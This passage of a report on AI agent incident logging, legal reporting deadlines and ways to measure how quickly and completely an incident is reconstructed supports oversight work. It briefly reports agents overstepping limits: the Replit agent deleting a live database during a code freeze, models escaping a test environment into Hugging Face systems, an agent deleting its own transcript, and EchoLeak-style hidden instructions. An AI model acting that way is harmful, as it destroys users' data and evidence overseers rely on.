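Recorders in other vehicles keep data for different lengths of time. A ship's voyage data recorder stores radar images, position and sound from the bridge. Newer models hold at least 48 hours of data in protected capsules and 30 days on a separate medium inside the ship. A car's event data recorder keeps only the moments around a crash. The US standard long required five seconds of data before the impact, and regulators decided in 2024 to raise this to 20 seconds. If an airbag deploys, the device locks the record against overwriting, so nobody has to cut the recorder's power to preserve it.

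United Nations Regulation 157 requires automated cars to carry another kind of data storage system, which logs when the automated system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when the driver overrode it. Investigators can tell from this log whether the person or the software was driving, but not why the software steered as it did. Similarly, an agent event log that recorded only approvals and handovers would help show who had authority, but not why the agent acted as it did.

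In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry an "ethical black box" that continuously records sensor readings and the robot's internal state. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, from the same year, discusses robots with an "ethical governor", a separate component that checks actions against ethical rules. It predicts that a log of the governor's states would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision. That may be true for a component with rules that a person can read, but a language model has no such component. Even for robots, the paper left open which data to record, how often and over what period.

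*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) followed with a draft standard. Under the draft, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, and the recorder must not affect how the robot operates. This conflicts with one of the draft's selling points, that a robot could answer the question "Why did you just do that?" Winfield and colleagues concede in a footnote that a robot reading its black box to answer would break the one-way rule.

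Other parts of the draft are weaker. The recorder's fields for the robot's decisions, the reasons for them and all sensor readings are optional. The only compulsory contents of an operational record are technical details such as times, the record's size and a checksum (a number computed from the data to reveal errors). The checksum would catch accidental damage, but because it is not cryptographic, anyone who altered a record could compute a matching one. The recorder may also run as a software module inside the robot's own controller. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) described a rugged unit designed to survive accidents, which would have protected the data better.

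The idea has since spread beyond robots. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) includes the ethical black box as a design pattern for AI systems in general, but notes that designers must first work out what to measure. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which volunteer investigators combined witness interviews with black box data. Exercises like this are probably a better guide to what a recorder should store than a list drawn up in advance.

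### What carries over to agents

Several research systems for agents take their name from flight recorders, but the comparison only partly holds. Engineers know in advance which physical quantities govern a flight, so they can fix a list of 88 to record. Nobody could write such a list for an agent. In the Replit case, the decisive variable may have been whether one sentence about a code freeze was in the model's input, and in the next incident it could be a line on a web page. However, while a flight recorder samples physical quantities, a harness can store the exact text that the model received and produced at every step. No fixed list can cover the state of the outside world, and the record will include a database's contents before a command only if somebody arranged to capture them.

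An agent that runs commands on the computer where its harness writes the transcript can also delete that transcript, perhaps by accident while freeing up disk space. OpenClaw, for example, keeps both its transcript and its runtime log on its owner's machine. Aviation has had a mild version of this problem. A 1963 patent filing for a cockpit sound recorder included a switch that let the pilot erase the tape after a safe flight, but the aircraft itself cannot edit the recording. One-way data flow therefore matters more for agents than for aircraft, and it requires storing the log on a separate system, under credentials that the agent does not have.

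The same arrangement replaces crash protection. Heat and impact are irrelevant to most agent logs, but any log stored on the volume wiped in lifeof_jer's nine-second deletion would presumably have been deleted too. This report proposes a reasonable equivalent of the ED-112A tests, which is that the record should survive the most destructive action the agent's permissions allow.

A minimum duration also suits agents, provided that it reflects how long incidents take to notice, which for agents can be weeks. The automatic lock in cars is a better model than the circuit breaker in aircraft, because an alert about an agent should suspend the deletion of its logs without waiting for a person. The annual read-out needs little adaptation. An engineer can pick an ordinary run and check whether the log contains the model's exact input at each step. An up-to-date list of which company holds which records,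 and whom to call there, is a rough equivalent of the locator beacon. The draft standard for robots already requires the name and contact details of a responsible person.

State-run investigation is the hardest part to copy, partly because of the number of incidents. IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA count 269 airline accidents worldwide from 2018 to 2023, of which 57 percent led to a final report. Wang and colleagues counted 136 agent incidents in ten months, including demonstrations and test failures. A public body could investigate only the worst of these. The procedure for comments could work without a treaty, though. After an incident like Replit's, the customer, the company running the harness and the model's developer could each see the evidence and the draft account, and attach any dissent.

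## How soon does the law require an account?

Air accident investigators have 30 days to produce a preliminary report. A European company that loses personal data has 72 hours to notify the authorities, and a bank must send its first notice within four hours of classifying a computer incident as major. Legislators wrote most of these rules for hacks and server failures, but the deadlines can also apply when an agent causes the harm. They are the closest thing to an official view of how quickly an organization should be able to explain an incident.

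Five of the rules concern data and computer security in general. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data. NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, covers significant incidents in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms. In the United States, listed companies disclose material cyber incidents to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require operators of critical infrastructure to report to CISA.

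The remaining rules concern AI. The EU's AI Act requires logging and reporting for "high-risk" systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the largest models.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | What the report must say about cause | Status, December 2026 |
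|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours where feasible | Nothing specific | In force; amendment proposed |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours; 72 hours; one month after the 72-hour report | First, any suspicion of a malicious act; finally, the likely root cause or type of threat | In force through national laws |
| DORA, Article 19 | Classification as major, or awareness | 4 hours from classification and normally 24 from awareness; 72 hours after that notice; one month after the second report | Root cause, in the final report | In force |
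| SEC, Item 1.05 | Decision that the incident is material | 4 business days | Nothing specific | Applied since December 2023; banks seek repeal |
| CIRCIA | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Weaknesses exploited and methods used, where known (proposed) | Final rule awaiting approval |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | None | Keep logs for at least six months | None | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
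| AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 if it disrupts critical infrastructure | A causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Postponed in effect |
| EU code of practice | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; updates every four weeks; 60 days after resolution | Chain of events, then a root cause analysis | Applies to signatories |
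| SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing specific | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Nothing specific | From 1 January 2027 |

### What has changed

Companies probably have nothing to report under Article 73 of the AI Act until December 2027, although the reporting duty formally began on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12 and 19 now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the date for Article 73, but that article covers only high-risk systems,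 and the provisions that define those systems are among the postponed ones.

The final guidance on Article 73 is also late. The European Commission invited comments on a draft in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated around the time of the Omnibus, lists it as unpublished.

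A separate bill, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and NIS2. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limit it to breaches likely to put people at high risk. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that disagreement over the bill had delayed a vote planned for 29 June. Companies have to plan for the 72-hour deadline until the bill passes.

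CIRCIA has taken even longer. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA proposed its rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it remained on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The final text may differ from the 2024 proposal. CISA held more public meetings in June, which *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) took as a sign of changes to come.

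The New York law is close to California's, but its deadline is much shorter. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. The two periods may also start at different points. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul described the 72 hours as running from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. California's period starts at discovery, so a developer that took two weeks to make that determination could report to California first.

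### Why the reports come in stages

NIS2 requires three reports because an authority needs different information at different times. The early warning, due within 24 hours, lets the authority offer help and warn other companies. In it, the company must state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact. The company then has another month to submit a final report, which must describe the incident in detail and give the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it. If the incident is still ongoing at that point, the company sends a progress report and submits the final report within a month of handling the incident.

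DORA follows the same pattern but sets shorter deadlines at the start. The final report is due once the firm has completed its root cause analysis and can replace its damage estimates with actual figures, even if repairs are unfinished.

The EU code of practice comes closest to requiring a causal chain in this report's sense. A developer's first report must describe the events that led to the harm and the model's involvement, as far as it knows them. The root cause analysis can follow later, and must cover the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The AI Act itself is vaguer. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes it as obliging developers of these models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay.

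Neither California nor New York ever requires a developer to report an incident's cause, so a developer could comply with both laws without finding out why its model acted as it did. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the contents of a New York report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California's list is the same.

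### What counts as becoming aware

Most of these deadlines run from when the organization becomes aware of the incident, which may be long after it happened. Suppose one company's agent sends customer records to the wrong recipient. The company notices within an hour but notifies the authority 80 hours later, so it has missed the GDPR deadline unless it can justify the delay. A second company's agent makes the same mistake every day for five months before anyone notices, and the company notifies the authority 70 hours after that. It has met the deadline, although its customers were exposed for far longer.

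Regulators have tried to limit how late a company can be considered to have become aware of an incident. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, regards a company as aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. In *Guidelines 9/2022*, the Board allows a short investigation before the reporting period starts but expects the company to begin it promptly. A 2024 Commission regulation applies a similar test to cloud providers and other digital companies under NIS2. In its proposed CIRCIA rule, CISA wrote that the preliminary analysis needed to form a reasonable belief should usually take "hours, not days", and that technical experts rather than executives would generally do it.

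The SEC gives a company four business days to disclose an incident, starting when the company determines that the incident is material to investors. The company must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. For example, the SEC would consider it unreasonable for a board committee to deliberately put off its meeting beyond the time its members normally need to convene. A company can still spend weeks on an honest assessment before the four days begin.

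An Irish case shows that not knowing about a breach isn't always a defence. In 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 over a bug that had made some users' private tweets public. Twitter's Irish company, which was legally responsible for the data, notified the regulator on 8 January 2019, a day after it learned of the problem. But staff at its American parent, which processed the data for it, had recognized a possible breach by 3 January, and a failure to follow internal procedure had delayed their telling the Irish company. The regulator decided the Irish company should have known by 3 January. It also found that the company had not documented the breach well enough for anyone to verify whether it had complied.

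The same problem could easily arise with agents, because a transcript may plainly describe the damage hours before any person reads it. It is unclear whether the organization counts as aware at that point. A regulator that followed the Irish reasoning might well ask why nobody was reading the transcripts, especially if the agent's output had flagged the loss. The customer's position is somewhat better when a vendor runs the agent, because under the Board's guidelines the customer normally becomes aware when the vendor tells it. The vendor must do so without undue delay.

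Under the code of practice, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the harm, not merely that the harm occurred. If a customer gets the model through another company's coding tool, the developer may be the last to learn that its model was involved.

### Which agent incidents trigger a report

Many agent incidents would not trigger any of these duties. If European law covered the Replit deletion, it would count as a breach, because the GDPR's definition includes accidental loss of personal data, even without an intruder. But a company does not have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and the loss of business contacts for about a day probably meets that exception. Lemkin would still have had to document the breach internally. Under the Board's guidelines, that record should include the causes, which Lemkin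 could not have established without Replit's logs.

The AI rules would probably not have applied to the Replit deletion. An ordinary coding agent is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The code of practice covers only serious incidents, such as deaths, major cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to property, involving models that pose "systemic risk". California's law is narrower. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster, New York defines catastrophic risk in the same way.

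Even serious incidents can fall outside the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the AI Act required OpenAI to report this intrusion but may not require reports of future ones. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many there had been and where they affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Since the Commission still had to ask for the number of incidents, it probably did not have a causal chain for each one.

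### Keeping the evidence until the report is due

An organization can meet a deadline for explaining an incident only if the evidence still exists. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It prescribes specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Article 19 will require providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would cover incidents noticed after the 30-day default retention period at some model providers has ended. But the articles do not expressly require a record of the full input at each step, so a provider might comply with logs that do not show whether the input included a particular instruction.

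Article 73 also prohibits the provider from altering the AI system after a serious incident in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, until it has informed the authorities. A company that wants to tighten its agent's instructions right after the incident would have to tell the authorities first, because the change might overwrite evidence.

The Omnibus on AI gave the AI Office a related power over systems it supervises directly, which include most systems built by the same company as the underlying model. The Office can order such a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order can preserve only what still exists, so it works best if the company has notified the Office early. CISA's proposed rule would avoid this dependence on early notice by requiring companies that report an incident to preserve the relevant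 logs and other forensic evidence for two years.

### Targets derived from the deadlines

The laws do not state what an organization should know about an agent at each deadline. We propose the following targets, which translate the required reports into questions that an agent investigation must answer.

| Time after awareness | Deadlines behind the target | What the organization should be able to establish |
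|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | NIS2, DORA, SB 53 in emergencies | Which agent acted, whether it can still act, what it seems to have harmed, and whether an outsider may have steered it |
| 72 hours | GDPR, NIS2, CIRCIA, RAISE Act | The tool calls that did the damage, the credentials behind them, and the systems, records and people affected |
| 15 days | Article 73, code of practice, SB 53 | The sequence of events from the task to the harm, and whether the agent's actions probably caused it |
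| About one month | NIS2, DORA | Why the agent acted as it did, and which safeguards failed |

The 24-hour target requires little knowledge of cause, except that the organization must say whether it suspects a malicious act. To do that, it has to consider whether the agent made a mistake or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in an email or web page, as in EchoLeak. The tool calls might look the same in both cases, so investigators need quick access to what the agent had read, although a reasonable suspicion is enough at this stage.

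The GDPR's 72-hour report must give the approximate number of people and records affected, where possible. If an agent deleted a table, investigators may be able to get the count from a backup. If it copied data to an outside address, they need the contents of each tool call, because a log that records only that 300 uploads occurred doesn't show whose data they contained. The 72-hour report in CIRCIA's proposed rule would also have to describe the weaknesses exploited and the attacker's methods, where the company knows them.

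The 15-day target is the first that depends on a link between the agent and the harm. Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider establishes this link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and 15 days is the maximum. The code of practice gives some developers only five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer of a leading model should aim to have a first version of the sequence within the same week.

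The legal deadlines can be slightly longer than "about one month" because the periods add up. Under NIS2, a company can send its final report as late as 72 hours plus one month after becoming aware of the incident, or up to 34 days. Under DORA, a firm that takes a full day for its first notice has 24 hours, then 72 hours, then one month, or up to 35 days. Under the code, the final report is due 60 days after the incident has been resolved, which could be much later. NIS2 also requires only the likely root cause, so a company could comply with an explanation that further investigation overturns. Such an explanation would not count as the endpoint for time-to-causal-chain.

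If NIS2 had applied to Replit, and the company had become aware of the incident on 18 July 2025, the reporting periods would have ended on 19 July, 21 July and 21 August. By 21 July, the company had confirmed the deletion, the data was back, and Masad had announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. That matches the 72-hour target fairly well. The root cause would have been due a month later. Replit may have established it without publishing it, which NIS2 would have allowed.

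### Do short deadlines produce wrong accounts?

Critics object that early reports are often wrong. In the first few days, the people who understand a system best are busy stopping the damage, and they may have only some of the logs. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) recounts that members of a US House subcommittee complained about restrictive timelines in the SEC's rule. In May 2025, five banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind the rule. Industry has objected more to how many companies and minor incidents CIRCIA would cover.

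Early accounts can be wrong. In October 2023, the identity management company Okta disclosed that an intruder had entered its customer support system, and in early November it put the number of affected customers at 134. Almost four weeks later, it announced that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of that system. Okta's investigators had missed this because they left a filter on when they recreated a report the intruder had run. They noticed the error because the intruder's file was larger than theirs.

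Agents make this worse because they can produce a plausible explanation within seconds. A company under pressure could ask the agent what happened and put the answer in its report. If Replit had done so on the first day, it might have told an authority that the data was unrecoverable and then had to withdraw the claim almost immediately.

Staged reporting rules allow early accounts to change. The GDPR lets companies provide information in phases, Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and the SEC requires an amended filing when missing information becomes available. Under CIRCIA, companies will have to send a supplement if they learn something substantially new or different. Early reports also require so little detail about cause that a careful company can avoid guessing. Under NIS2, notification does not in itself increase a company's liability, and according to act legal, the Commission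 does not treat a report about a general-purpose model as an admission of wrongdoing.

This answer works well for confidential reports to a regulator that will receive a final version. It works less well for SEC filings, because investors may trade on the first version before the company corrects it. It also depends on somebody continuing the investigation. California lets a developer amend its report but does not require a final one, so the developer might never correct a mistaken first account.

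Penalties for errors could encourage companies to be vague. Under the Omnibus on AI, the AI Office can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information, and a cautious lawyer might respond by removing anything uncertain from a draft. The code of practice takes a better approach by having developers record what they do not yet know. A first report can give the exact command an agent ran and state that the reason is still unknown. An authority can act on that, and the company will not have to retract a guess about the cause.

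## How should the speed of a reconstruction be measured?

Legal deadlines set the latest date for each report, but they don't measure how long an organization took to explain an incident. Security and reliability teams have timed their responses for decades, mostly with averages such as MTTR, which can mean the mean time to respond, repair, recover or resolve. Because of this ambiguity, *Incident response metrics*, a guide from the software vendor Rootly, recommends that teams pick one meaning and define when the clock starts and stops.

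### What teams already measure

An outage at the internet company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 shows how much the usual measures can differ. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's servers read every few minutes, and the software that routed customers' traffic failed. The times below come from Cloudflare's (2025) timeline.

| Measure | Interval | Cloudflare outage |
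|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Start of harm to first alert | 3 minutes |
| Time to acknowledge | First alert to start of work | 1 minute |
| Time to diagnose | First alert to confidence about the trigger | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| Time to mitigate | First alert to end of the main harm | 2 hours 59 minutes |
| Time to resolve | First alert to normal service | 5 hours 35 minutes |

Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down too. They reduced the harm half an hour before they were confident of the trigger, so mitigation can come before diagnosis. The timeline doesn't record when they traced the oversized file to the permissions change, the step that would have completed the causal chain.

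For intrusions, the best-known measure is dwell time, the period an attacker spends in a network before anyone notices. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a median of 14 days for the 2025 cases of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, up from 11 a year earlier. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the 602 organizations in IBM's annual survey took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the samples differ and a few very long cases raise a mean far more than a median. Neither source measures how long it took to explain an incident.

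Some newer measures time the diagnosis itself. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that investigates failures at Meta. It produced a first useful hypothesis after a median of 7.0 minutes and a final conclusion after about 15. *C-RE-ACT* (2026) reports a median of 53 seconds for an agent that traces faults in mobile networks, and a vendor's benchmark, *Causely* (2026), uses "mean time-to-diagnosis" to compare AI tools. These figures measure how long a program ran, whether or not its diagnosis was right. Diviner identified the exact root cause in only 45 percent of scored cases.

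Averages are especially unreliable when incidents are few and unlike one another. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used repeated random simulations to show that mean times to recovery and mitigation are poorly suited to making decisions or judging trends. Suppose a company has ten incidents in a year. Nine take 55 hours in total to reconstruct and the tenth takes 200, so the mean is 25.5 hours. If the next year is identical except that the tenth takes 20 hours, the mean falls to 7.5, and managers might credit a new tool for a change that came from one incident.

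*Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response* (Abid and Nanda, 2025) raises a different objection, that the classic averages are poorly suited to AI incidents because an attacker can succeed in minutes or seconds. It proposes timing how quickly a company cuts off an attacker's access to AI tools, and rates ten minutes or less as good. NHIMG, an industry site, recommends recording separate timestamps for each stage of an agent incident to show where a delay arose, which an average can hide. Both approaches stop timing at containment.

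### A clock for agent incidents

*The Metric AI Security is Missing* (Moore, 2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, proposes what appears to be the closest existing measure, "Mean Time to Durable Improvement". Causal chain analysis is one of its eight steps, but the measured time continues until the organization has verified that the agent cannot easily repeat the behaviour. A company that took a day to explain an incident and three months to make repairs would therefore get the same score as one that took three months to explain it and a day to make repairs.

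This report proposes a clock with five timestamps:

| Timestamp | What it marks |
|---|---|
| First harmful act | The earliest tool call that caused harm or crossed a boundary |
| First alert | The earliest sign of trouble to reach the organization, from a monitor, an employee or an outsider |
| First attribution to an agent | The first dated statement that an agent took the action |
| First full causal chain | The first dated account that explains every link from the originating conditions to the harm |
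| Last material correction | The latest change to that account that matters, under the test below |

Time-to-causal-chain runs from the first alert to the first full causal chain. If that chain needs material correction, the time runs to the last such correction instead, because the final account did not exist until then.

Timing a reconstruction from the alert separates the quality of the investigation from the quality of the monitoring. An organization should still publish the delay between the incident and the alert, since evidence may expire in that time. Timing should start at the alert even if nobody reads it, or an organization could improve its score by ignoring its alerts. This is stricter than most legal deadlines, which start when the organization becomes aware of the incident.

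Attribution needs its own timestamp because an agent often works through a person's account, so the log may show an employee's name. In the Replit case, attribution took no time because Lemkin was using the agent himself. A full causal chain must include why the agent acted as it did, and timing continues while any link is marked "unknown".

### When does an account count as final?

A hacking case from 2023 shows how long an account of an incident can keep changing. Hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged login tokens to read email at government agencies and other organizations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) dates the first alert to 16 June, at the State Department. Ten days later, Microsoft discovered that the hackers had signed the tokens with a stolen key, and concluded that the intrusion was larger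 than it had thought. Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department 21 June as the date the hackers accessed its data, but logs later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft also reported three affected accounts to the British authorities before finding more victims.

On 6 September, 82 days after the alert, Microsoft published a likely cause, which was that a memory snapshot from a 2021 system crash had contained the key. The Board found that Microsoft had no evidence of this. TechTarget quotes the Board's finding that Microsoft acknowledged the inaccuracy in November but did not correct its post until 12 March 2024, 270 days after the alert. The investigation had looked complete after 82 days, but when the Board published its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

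Microsoft had told the Board that the errors in its post were "not material", and the Board disagreed, as The Stack reports. To settle such disputes, this report proposes that a correction is material if it changes any of the following:

- **Actor:** who or what took the harmful action. The Swedish broadcaster's finding that a person had deleted its show, after a headline blamed an agent, would count.
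- **Cause:** why it happened, or which safeguard failed. Microsoft's withdrawal of the crash explanation would count, and would restart the clock because it left a link unexplained.
- **Scope:** what was harmed, how much or for how long. The new date at the Commerce Department would count because it added 15 days of possible access.
- **Victim:** who was harmed. The additional British victims would count.

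Moving a timestamp by two minutes would not be material unless it changed the order of events. Small changes to a count are harder to judge. A workable rule is that a revised count is material if it means the organization has to notify someone else or repair something else.

CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) sets a broader test for a supplementary report, because "substantial new or different information" includes required details that the company did not have at first. For measuring speed, filling a gap that the company had openly marked should count as completing the chain, while replacing a wrong answer should count as a correction.

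If a measure depends on corrections, an organization can improve its result by no longer looking for errors, so corrections from outsiders have to count too. An organization that publishes a reconstruction time should also list later corrections and state how long the current account has stood, such as "24 hours, uncorrected after 90 days". Each correction should be dated to when the organization learned of the error. The delay before it corrected its public account, about four months in Microsoft's case, should be reported separately.

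### One investigation, several speeds

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to remove duplicate customer accounts. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, the agent starts deleting accounts that are not duplicates. A customer complains on Monday morning, 60 hours later. Engineers suspect a faulty script until hour 66, when they find the agent's tool calls. By hour 84 they have a reconstruction that covers every link. The agent seems to have read a vague instruction in the transcript as permission to delete inactive accounts, so the company rewrites the instruction.

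At hour 300, a comparison with a backup shows that the agent also deleted accounts in a second country. At hour 420, an engineer compares the model's recorded input with the original instruction and finds a sentence missing. That sentence protected inactive accounts, and the harness had dropped it when condensing the conversation.

| Interval | Hours |
|---|---|
| First harmful act to first alert | 60 |
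| First alert to attribution | 6 |
| Attribution to first full causal chain | 18 |
| First alert to first full causal chain | 24 |
| First full causal chain to last material correction | 336 |
| First alert to last material correction (time-to-causal-chain) | 360 |
| First harmful act to last material correction | 420 |

The company could truthfully advertise an 18-hour analysis even though a customer waited two and a half weeks for the explanation. Under the definition proposed here, the reconstruction took 360 hours, or 15 days. A fair summary would give the first full chain at 24 hours after the alert, a correction of scope at 240 and a correction of cause at 360. The 336 hours between the first full chain and the correction of cause may matter most to the customers, because for those two weeks the company relied on a repair that left the real cause in place.

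### Unfinished investigations

Some investigations never reconstruct the full chain of events because the logs of how an intrusion began are gone by the time anyone notices it. Kutscher describes attackers who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep logs for only 90.

If an investigation has run for 60 days without an answer, its final duration is unknown but will be more than 60 days. Statisticians call such data censored. Suppose an organization has had ten agent incidents and explained seven of them, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 15 and 40 days. The other three are still open after 4, 30 and 60 days. The finished cases alone have a median of 5 days and a mean of 10.6 days. These figures are too low because slow investigations are the most likely to still be open.

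A survival curve uses all ten cases. It estimates the share of investigations that remain without an answer at each age. The standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses this formula:

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every age tᵢ up to t at which an investigation finished

Here nᵢ is the number of investigations known to have reached age tᵢ without an answer, and dᵢ is the number that finished at that age. In the example, the share falls to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 over the first three days. The case open at day 4 then drops out of the calculation, leaving six. The next finish lowers the share to 0.7 × 5/6 = 0.58, and the one on day 8 lowers it to 0.58 × 4/5 = 0.47. The median is the age at which the curve first reaches one half or less, so it is 8 days rather than 5. The curve is still at 0.175 on day 60, when the data end, so the 90th percentile (the time within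 which nine in ten investigations finish) is more than 60 days.

The method assumes that open cases are no harder than finished ones were at the same age. This assumption fails if a company closes its hardest cases as "cause unknown" and drops them from the calculation on the day it closes them. An abandoned investigation should instead stay in the calculation as unanswered until the date of the report.

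Published figures often do not resolve this problem. Diviner's times cover only completed runs, and Ghosh and colleagues note that some incidents never get a definitive cause. If Diviner found the exact cause in 45 percent of all its investigations, a curve for that outcome would level off at 55 percent and have no median. IBM's mean may have a related problem. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the survey covers organizations that had an incident between March 2025 and February 2026. If those dates refer to when the breaches began, the later ones could not have lasted 247 days before IBM published its results.

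An organization should report the median and a high percentile, such as the 90th, from the survival curve, because it can't calculate a true mean while cases are open, and one extreme case can dominate the mean even after they close. The median describes an ordinary case, and the 90th percentile is the time that the slowest tenth of cases meet or exceed. Rootly recommends publishing both beside the mean, separately for each level of severity. With only ten incidents, one or two cases determine the 90th percentile, so the organization should also list the reconstruction time for each incident.

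### Published turnaround bands

*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) defines five levels of readiness to answer an outsider's question about an agent's decision, and gives reconstruction times for the lowest three. At the lowest level, staff assemble evidence by hand after someone challenges a decision, which takes days to weeks. At the second, the organization has formal governance processes but still reconstructs decisions manually, in hours to days. At the third, the software records the necessary properties by design, and automated reconstruction takes minutes to hours. The top two levels add testing and continuous monitoring.

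Solozobov calls the thresholds for these bands "proposed design parameters" and leaves their calibration to a later benchmark. The bands overlap, so a turnaround of five hours fits both the second level and the third. They also cover a narrower task than time-to-causal-chain. A company could answer a single question, such as who authorized a deletion, within minutes and still need weeks to explain why the agent carried it out.

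## How can the completeness of a reconstruction be measured?

A fast reconstruction can still leave out most of an incident, so an organization also needs to state how much of the incident it has established. A claim such as "90 percent complete" means little unless readers know what was measured. It could be the share of events recovered, causal links recovered or questions answered, and the same log can yield very different percentages for each.

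### Events, links and questions

In a variant of the invented case in which an agent deleted customer accounts that were not duplicates, ten events explain what happened: a manager's instruction, the condensation in which the harness dropped a sentence protecting inactive accounts, a search of the account table, six batches of deletions and a final report. Suppose log A lacks only the condensation and log B lacks five of the six deletion batches.

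The causal chain has four links. The instruction led to the condensed text, the condensed text to the agent's choice of accounts, that choice to the deletion calls, and the calls to the loss. The company has five questions: who assigned the task, which accounts the agent deleted, whether the model's input still contained the protective sentence, what needs fixing, and whether the accounts can be restored. The company can't answer the last question from either log, because the answer depends on the backups.

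| Measure | Log A (no condensation) | Log B (one deletion batch of six) |
|---|---|---|
| Events recovered | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Causal links recovered | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Questions answered | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Log A looks far better if the company counts events, but only log B shows what went wrong. A customer who wants to know whether the agent deleted a particular account would still prefer log A. We therefore propose reporting all three percentages, each with a list of what is missing.

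*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures that approximate the completeness of a reconstruction. Action Coverage Rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. It can reach 100 percent even if every entry records only that the agent called some tool, so the paper pairs it with Record Fidelity, the average share of necessary fields, such as arguments and outputs, that survive for each recorded action.

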